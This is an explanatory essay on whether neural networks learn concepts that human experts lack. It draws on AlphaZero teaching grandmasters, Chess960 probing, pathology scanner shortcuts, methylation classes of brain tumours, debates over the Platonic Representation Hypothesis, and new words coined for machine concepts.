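This is a weak test of whether experts lack a concept. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so even a familiar concept might fit those games slightly better than human games, and a tiny advantage is enough to pass. Human games also record only the moves that people played, not every idea they understood and rejected.

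### Four grandmasters

A better test is whether top players can find the moves. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

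| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to the square e3, near the centre, as players learn to do. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

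Black's pawn on h6 can't move back, and it leaves a weakness near the square where Black's king takes shelter. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. That is 9 points for 6 by the usual count, yet White stands better because Black's king is vulnerable. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

Another puzzle for this concept also begins with a quiet move, by White's queen. The move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's king, which gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the idea "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

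### How much the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters improved, but the study is too small to show how much such teaching helps. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual standard error across concepts would be at least 0.32. The improvement may well be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

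There was also no control group. Because the puzzles were randomly assigned, the later ones were unlikely to be systematically easier, but practice could still explain the improvement. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might expect surprising moves and look for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas. Results from the student networks suggest that practice matters, since the networks also improved on positions unrelated to the concept. Researchers could separate the effect of practice from that of learning the concepts by teaching some grandmasters one set of concepts and testing them on another.

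The study also didn't measure whether the grandmasters played better chess afterwards. There is some evidence of such improvement in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human players improved by learning from the unconventional moves of superhuman programs, but that finding doesn't identify the concepts they learned.

### A concept known only by examples

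Even if the grandmasters learned from the examples, they may not have learned AlphaZero's concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description is broad and would fit a great deal of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They also say that the separate elements were already known and only their combination was new.

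The lack of a definition isn't decisive, since exemplar theories hold that people learn ordinary categories from remembered examples too. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for machines' concepts. Schut and colleagues agree that a new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. They avoided this problem by using puzzles.

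But a person who shares a concept should be able to recognise new cases of it and reject others. The grandmasters only had to find good moves, which they could do without noticing that the puzzles formed groups. A direct test would be to give them a mixture of new positions from several concepts, ask them to sort these, and compare their groups with AlphaZero's using a measure such as ARI. If they found the right moves but sorted the positions no better than chance, they would have learned to play more like AlphaZero without acquiring its categories.

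In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three chess players of different strengths rated how consistently each of the network's features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features that match familiar concepts, such as forks and pins, and others that match lesser-known patterns. Such features are easier to check than AlphaZero's plans because they apply to squares on the board rather than long sequences of moves.

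### Chess without familiar openings

A model can also match human concepts in familiar positions but not in unfamiliar ones. Chess960 keeps the ordinary rules but shuffles the pieces on each side's back row, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used Chess960 to test an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that chooses its moves without search. The model plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is closer to amateur level in Chess960.

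The researchers tested six concepts: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on either side of the board, open files and diagonals, and knight outposts (squares deep in the opponent's territory where a pawn protects a knight). For standard chess they used labelled positions from an existing collection of 1,500. For Chess960, strong players annotated 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe, including a version of Schut and colleagues' concept vectors. The table gives the average accuracy over the six concepts, in per cent:

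| Training and test positions | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 82 | 77 | 62 |
| Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Both kinds combined | 83 | 75 | 64 |
| Chess960 only | 72 | 65 | 60 |

The paper's abstract describes a 10 to 20 per cent fall in accuracy when probes trained on standard chess were tested on Chess960 positions. The detailed results show falls of 1 to 12 percentage points for single concepts. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. But the probes may have picked up cues that are common only in the standard positions they were trained on. When the researchers trained the probes on Chess960 positions instead, average accuracy rose for the small neural network but fell for the other two. Those falls may reflect a lack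 of examples, since there were only 40 positions per concept.

With standard positions, accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70 to 85 per cent at layers 2 and 5 to usually 50 to 65 per cent at layer 15. In Chess960, the accuracy of probes trained on standard positions dropped sharply in the early layers and then stayed low, while probes trained only on Chess960 gave erratic results. The researchers infer that the model becomes less human-like with depth as its processing shifts towards choosing good moves.

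The decline resembles what McGrath and colleagues found for threats and material, and the possible explanations are the same. Later layers may discard a concept after using it, or store it in a less accessible form. The high accuracy at early layers may also be weak evidence of what the model learned, because advanced pawns and open files can be read almost directly from the list of pieces and squares in its input. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, the researchers report no comparison with the raw board or an untrained network.

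The drop in playing strength is better evidence that the model depends on familiar positions, since measuring it doesn't require probes. Still, memorisation can't fully explain how such models play. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size and tested it on positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles.

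## What a mismatch reveals

When a network groups a painting differently from art historians, the network may be wrong, the historians may be wrong, or both groupings may be sound. There are at least six explanations for such a mismatch, and researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a network places Vermeer's *The Milkmaid* with nineteenth-century Realist pictures of kitchens instead of with Baroque paintings:

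| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The extraction method or the measure produced the mismatch | Analyse the same network with other methods, random seeds and measures |
| The network uses a shortcut, such as the subject | Show it kitchens in both styles, and both styles without kitchens |
| The photographs lack the information | Add it, for example by giving the network each painting's date |
| The network's task calls for a different cut | Train it on the same photographs for another task |
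| The expert scheme is at fault | Compare both groupings with evidence that neither used, such as records of who taught whom |
| The network has a sound concept that experts lack | Teach it to art historians and see whether they improve at a task with right answers, such as dating unsigned pictures |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. It makes sense to test the method first, because the test takes little effort and an unstable grouping needs no further explanation.

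### Mismatches from the method

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can return different features, so a category that is missing from one may appear in the other. The measure of agreement can also create a mismatch. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared image models with language models by the overlap between their nearest neighbours:

s = average over all items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

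N_A(i) is the set of k items closest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for model B. If a photograph and its caption have three of their ten nearest neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3.

Duplicates in a dataset can produce a false mismatch. One experiment started with one image per caption and added generated images for each, up to 12. The overlap between image neighbours and caption neighbours fell, although the models had not changed. An image's nearest neighbour was now often another image for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour still described something else. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers merged the duplicates and kept the neighbourhood radius constant. A museum with a dozen photographs of each painting could have the same problem.

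### Scanners as a shortcut

A mismatch that remains after these checks may still come from a shortcut, as when a model uses forests to recognise Romanticism. In pathology, the source of an image is a common shortcut because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. If a model groups images by source, its groups will not match any scheme based on disease.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to find and remove this cue. They had two images of each of 8,141 samples of prostate tissue, one from each of two scanning set-ups, so the tissue in a pair was the same and only the source differed. They proceeded in four steps:

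1. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on a pathology model's representations of both sets of images.
2. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sources apart, and ranked the SAE features by how strongly they pointed to the second source.
3. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. It learned only from images from the first source.
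4. They tested this classifier on both sources and on four unfamiliar sets of images, including some from thinner or thicker slices of tissue.

| Representation | AUROC, two known sources | AUROC, four unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| SAE with all features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| SAE without 256 source features | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| SAE without 3,500 source features | 0.692 | 0.622 |

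Removing 3,500 features gave the best result on unfamiliar images, but the gain over the original model was only 0.008. The gap between known and unfamiliar images was 0.07 both before and after the removal. On thin slices, the result fell from 0.605 to 0.586. The remaining classifier also had only 340 features, and a small classifier may generalise better whichever features it loses. Removing 3,500 random features instead would show how much of the gain comes from the classifier's smaller size.

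The researchers did use random removal as a control for another measure, which looks at the 20 nearest neighbours of each sample:

DoRI = (y − E_y) / E_y − (d − E_d) / E_d

Here y is the share of neighbours with the same outcome, d is the share from the same source, and E_y and E_d are the shares expected by chance. With two equally common outcomes and two equally common sources, both expected shares are 0.5. If 12 of the 20 neighbours share the outcome and 14 share the source, the index is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the source has more influence than the disease. Removing source features raised the index steadily, while removing random features hardly changed it until about a thousand were gone. This is good evidence that an image's source affected which samples the model treated as similar, even though correcting for it did little to improve prediction.

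### Distinctions that pictures lack

A learner can also miss a category because its input doesn't contain the distinction. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures and then had to sort new ones. The monkeys generalised many rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but failed on rules defined by culture. In this respect they were closer to networks trained only on images than to people.

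Such a test needs new pictures because several rules can fit the same examples. In Wang's illustration, a flamingo belongs to one group and a tuna to the other. The rule could separate birds from fish, pink animals from grey ones, or animals that fly from animals that swim. A penguin goes with the flamingo under the first rule and with the tuna under the last, so where a learner places it helps show which of those two rules the learner has inferred.

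Monkeys and image-only networks are very different, but both lack human language and culture. Their shared failure therefore suggests that the cause is missing information and not something peculiar to networks. This isn't proof, since monkeys may also be unfamiliar with the objects in the pictures. Researchers can test the explanation more cleanly in networks by adding captions and keeping the images the same.

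A category that humans invented can still be recognizable by sight. In *Learning ecological and artificial visual categories*, researchers trained people and rhesus monkeys to put pictures from four categories in a fixed order. One set of pictures was close-ups of paintings in distinctive styles, and the monkeys could classify these too. An image-only network might likewise learn the look of the Baroque without learning the parts of the category that depend on dates and places.

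### Different tasks

Two models with the same information may divide things differently without either being wrong. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, an image model may match the photograph most closely to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model may match the caption to one about the same make of car in any pose. A car dealer and a photographer might disagree in the same way about which cars are most alike.

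If retraining a network on the same data for a different task removes a mismatch, the original task was responsible for it. Sevetlidis's networks all learned from the same photographs of wild species, but those trained to name families lost much of the difference between species.

### Methylation classes of brain tumours

Brain tumours are the clearest case in which classes found by a program changed an expert scheme. DNA methylation consists of small chemical marks on DNA that influence which genes a cell uses. In a tumour, the pattern of marks reflects both the type of cell from which the tumour arose and changes that came later. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, measured these patterns in samples of nearly all the types in the World Health Organization's (WHO) classification. They clustered the samples without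 labels, both within each type and across types that look alike under the microscope. After several rounds they settled on 82 classes of tumour:

| Relation to the WHO classification | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Same as one WHO type | 29 |
| Subdivision of one type | 29 |
| Combines WHO grades | 8 |
| Boundaries cut across types | 11 |
| Absent from the WHO classification | 5 |

Only about a third of the classes matched a WHO type exactly, but most of the differences don't imply an error in either classification. Some classes subdivide a WHO type. Eight others combine grades, probably because grades describe how dangerous a tumour is, while methylation preserves traces of where it came from.

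To classify new tumours, the researchers trained a random forest, a set of 10,000 decision trees that each vote for a class. They converted the votes into a probability and accepted a match only if it was at least 0.9. They then applied the program to 1,104 new tumours, which pathologists had diagnosed without seeing its results:

- For 838 tumours (76 per cent), the program and the pathologists agreed.
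- For 127 tumours (12 per cent), the program found no match.
- For 139 tumours (13 per cent), they disagreed. After further molecular tests, pathologists changed 129 of these diagnoses to fit the methylation class and kept the other ten.

The changes mattered to patients because 92 of the 129 tumours also received a different grade, 53 of them a higher one. Five other centres also changed 12 per cent of their diagnoses overall, with individual centres ranging from 6 to 25 per cent. The main series had unusually many rare and difficult cases, so the rate would probably be lower in everyday practice. Pathologists re-examined only the disagreements, so errors shared by both methods would have gone unnoticed.

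The five classes outside the WHO scheme are better evidence of a gap in it than a wrong diagnosis is. A wrong diagnosis doesn't show that the scheme is wrong, because the patient may belong in another of its established categories. One of the five classes, a rare and aggressive tumour, had no settled definition in 2018. According to *High-grade astrocytoma with piloid features (HGAP)*, it began as a methylation class and was later named high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features. The WHO recognised it as a type in 2021. The 2021 list in *Advances in diffuse glial tumors diagnosis* also includes infant-type hemispheric glioma, which appears to correspond to another of the five.

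*Molecular neuropathology* explains that the astrocytoma's appearance varies widely and overlaps with that of other tumours, so pathologists had good reason to miss it. However, astrocytomas of this class tend to share certain mutations, which are evidence beyond the methylation pattern that the class is real. Testing an expert scheme requires this kind of additional evidence.

A match with the methylation class is now an essential criterion for diagnosing this tumour, as *A High-Grade Glioma, Not Elsewhere Classified in an Older Adult* notes. Agreement between the program and the WHO diagnosis therefore follows from the definition and is no longer evidence for either. The new scheme also has gaps. The same article describes a 72-year-old man whose tumour had features of both this astrocytoma and glioblastoma but matched no class. His doctors had to record it as "not elsewhere classified",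 a diagnosis with no standard treatment. More classes may be added, and *Diffuse astrocytoma, AYA-type, frequently MAPK-altered* describes 45 patients whose tumours share another methylation pattern.

### Sound concepts without a name

The methylation classes filled a gap in an existing scheme, but a model may also learn a concept for which experts have no scheme. Chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans found more of its moves in new positions than they had before, although it is uncertain whether they learned its concepts.

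In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, of Google DeepMind, point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the general concept behind the move. But one good move doesn't establish that there was such a concept. To establish that, researchers would need to find other positions where the same idea applies, and show that players do better once they have learned it.

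### Are the categories in the world?

How surprising a mismatch is depends on where categories come from. If they exist in the world, good learners should find the same ones, and a lasting mismatch suggests an error in the learned representation or the expert taxonomy.

The philosopher Richard Boyd described natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Wings and feathers go together, for example, because of birds' common descent and the way their bodies develop. A learner that discovers such a cluster can infer many properties from a few, whatever the task.

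John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extended a similar idea to learning systems in the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no effect at a distance. The position of each molecule in a gas doesn't matter to someone across the room, but the gas's temperature and pressure may. Different learners that must predict events from far away should therefore keep the same few summaries, and Wentworth expects people's ordinary concepts to be among them.

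Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the most specific prediction about neural networks. They proposed that networks with different data and training tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality, and gave three reasons:

- A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than a model that has to solve only a few.
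- Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also worked out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. Training then leads it towards representations f for which

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + c.

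P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the PMI that the study of artistic style used to connect patch concepts with image concepts.

Suppose that every event has one image and one description, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for images as for descriptions, so an image model and a language model would learn the same similarities without having seen each other's data. Colours come close to meeting these conditions. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and then by language models' representations of them. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

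Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence cannot convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. They also exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts, from their claim that models' representations are converging. Better language models resembled image models more closely, but the overlap between their nearest neighbours reached only 0.16 out of 1.

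### Tests of convergence

Later studies disagree about what that overlap shows. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, larger models can seem more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wide layers bias some similarity scores, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, though researchers often report only the highest-scoring pair. With 24 layers in one model and 32 in the other, the reported score is the highest of 768.

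To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the captions among the images, repeated the whole search for the best pair, and counted only similarity above what shuffling could produce. After this correction, measures of overall similarity mostly lost their upward trend. These included centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities. The overlap between nearest neighbours kept its trend, so the researchers concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

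Koepke and colleagues questioned even the agreement about neighbours. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. When Koepke's team searched 15 million items instead, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two image models, or two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of a million or more. When the team counted the nearest one per cent of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. Image and language models thus placed an item in the same rough region, but rarely gave it the same nearest neighbours.

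The researchers then wrote longer captions, in case the short ones had left out visual details. Agreement rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words and then levelled off, well below the agreement between two image models. Missing details therefore explain part of the mismatch, and the rest seems to come from how the models organise information. Some of the study's other figures fit its emphasis on broad categories less well. As a share of the agreement between image models, agreement on the order of pictures within a category (77 to 85 per cent) was about as high as agreement on the distances between categories (roughly 84 per cent).

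The trend for stronger language models to be more similar to an image model has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity did not keep rising with the newer models. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting the next word.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because their measures differ in strictness. For example, if a model stretches all its distances but keeps their order, every item keeps the same neighbours, yet CKA can fall. They also prove that adding items while k stays fixed shrinks the region each neighbourhood covers, so overlap falls at least partly because the test becomes stricter. Koepke's comparison with models of the same kind partly answers this objection, because those pairs stayed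 much more alike on the same test.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction for chance. In one family of language models, it changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this reversal to the search for the best pair of layers. The trend kept its original direction when they compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

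*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between items from the distances between them. It reports that models converge on relations both among neighbours and across a whole collection. To measure the latter, it links all the items into one tree with the shortest total length. But when Shi and colleagues compared image and language models this way, about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared were between nearest neighbours, so the tree adds little to the simpler measure based on neighbours.

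Even strong convergence between models would not show that their shared categories come from the world, because many models learn from overlapping parts of the internet. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), part of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, and a stronger hypothesis would have to cover how models use their representations in tasks.

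### Several right classifications

Pluralists hold that classifications serve purposes, and that several can be right at once. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), the philosopher John Dupré defends a version in which the world has many sets of real, ready-made categories. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks and gardeners have good reasons to keep them apart from lilies. Both groupings rest on properties the plants really have, and neither is more correct than the other. Goodman took a more radical position in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), arguing that the world has no ready-made categories and that a category's rightness depends on how well it fits a practice.

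The two sides make different predictions about expert schemes:

| | Categories are in the world | Categories serve purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes based on descent | Capable general models recover them without labels | Models recover them if their task rewards it |
| Schemes based on convention | Models recover them only if they learn the convention | The same |
| Strong models with different tasks | They become more alike | They may stay different |

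Both sides expect image-only networks to fail on culturally defined categories, so the monkey experiments don't favour either. Schemes based on descent are more informative because shared ancestry affects a whole organism, from genome to anatomy, so representing it should help a general model make many predictions. The match between Evo 2 and the tree of bacteria fits this expectation, but Evo 2's training task rewards recognising related genomes, so the match is also consistent with pluralism. Sevetlidis's networks, which lost information about species when they learned families, seem to favour the pluralists, but a defender of convergence can reply that naming families is the kind of narrow task that Huh and colleagues exempted.

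This exemption makes the convergence hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on the narrowness of the task. A fairer test would use general models with very different experience, such as one trained on plant genomes and another on recipes and gardening advice. If both came to arrange onions, garlic and lilies in the same way as they improved, a pluralist would find that hard to explain. If each settled on its own arrangement, defenders of the convergence hypothesis would have to explain why.

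Many expert taxonomies reflect both descent and convention. The branches of the bacterial tree represent descent, but the 95 per cent threshold for a species is partly a choice. A model that learned only from genomes might therefore recover the branches without the ranks. Differences in rank would then be expected, but a mismatch in the branches would suggest that either the model or the biologists had made an error.

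A large model can also contain both the botanist's and the cook's groupings, in different directions of the same representation. It then has no single taxonomy to compare with an expert scheme, and a low score may only mean that the researchers measured along the wrong direction.

### New words for machine concepts

If models do have concepts that experts lack, people will need a way to talk about them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words, partly to guard against wishful thinking. In 2017, for example, researchers found a single activation that followed the sentiment of film reviews and called it a sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the model has the human concept, but the two may differ in ways nobody has examined, and a new word would remind people to check. A useful word also has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative, which rules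 out most descriptions of individual activations.

The researchers demonstrated the idea by adding a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model. They trained only the new word's embedding, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent. They tried three such words:

- One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. The ordinary model never produced the required 400 words or more in their test, but with the new word many answers did.
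- Another stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a random target within 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- The last stood for whatever Gemma itself considered a good answer. Answers to requests for "extremely good" responses, with the new word in place of "good", received an average of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, and answers to requests for the opposite received 3.2.

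The first two words conveyed human concepts to the model. Only the last conveyed a concept from the model to people, and they learned a modest amount from it. Gemma refused when asked for the opposite of a good tiramisu recipe, which is consistent with its tendency to rate refusals poorly.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked a model what a new word meant. The researchers trained a word that made a newer version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack", which few people would connect with brevity. They call this a machine-only synonym, a word that affects the model's behaviour in a way people wouldn't expect. The example suggests that people may need help to understand a model's own explanation of a concept.

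Some researchers object to the proposal because they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen it. Another objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any new idea. Hewitt and his colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider it impractical, because a short word is easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". Other critics would prefer a complete map of a model's internal mechanisms. Hewitt and his colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm without coming to understand it.

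A more practical difficulty is that a word can work in a prompt without anyone understanding it. The new words in these experiments are lists of numbers, and people can learn their meaning only from the model's behaviour. Researchers also need to know that a concept is stable before they name it, or they may be naming artefacts of a single SAE.

The brain tumour classes went through such checks before they received official names. "High-grade astrocytoma with piloid features" is a new term for a category that pathologists could not reliably identify by eye. The term uses words they already knew, but its definition includes a match with a pattern that only a program can recognise.
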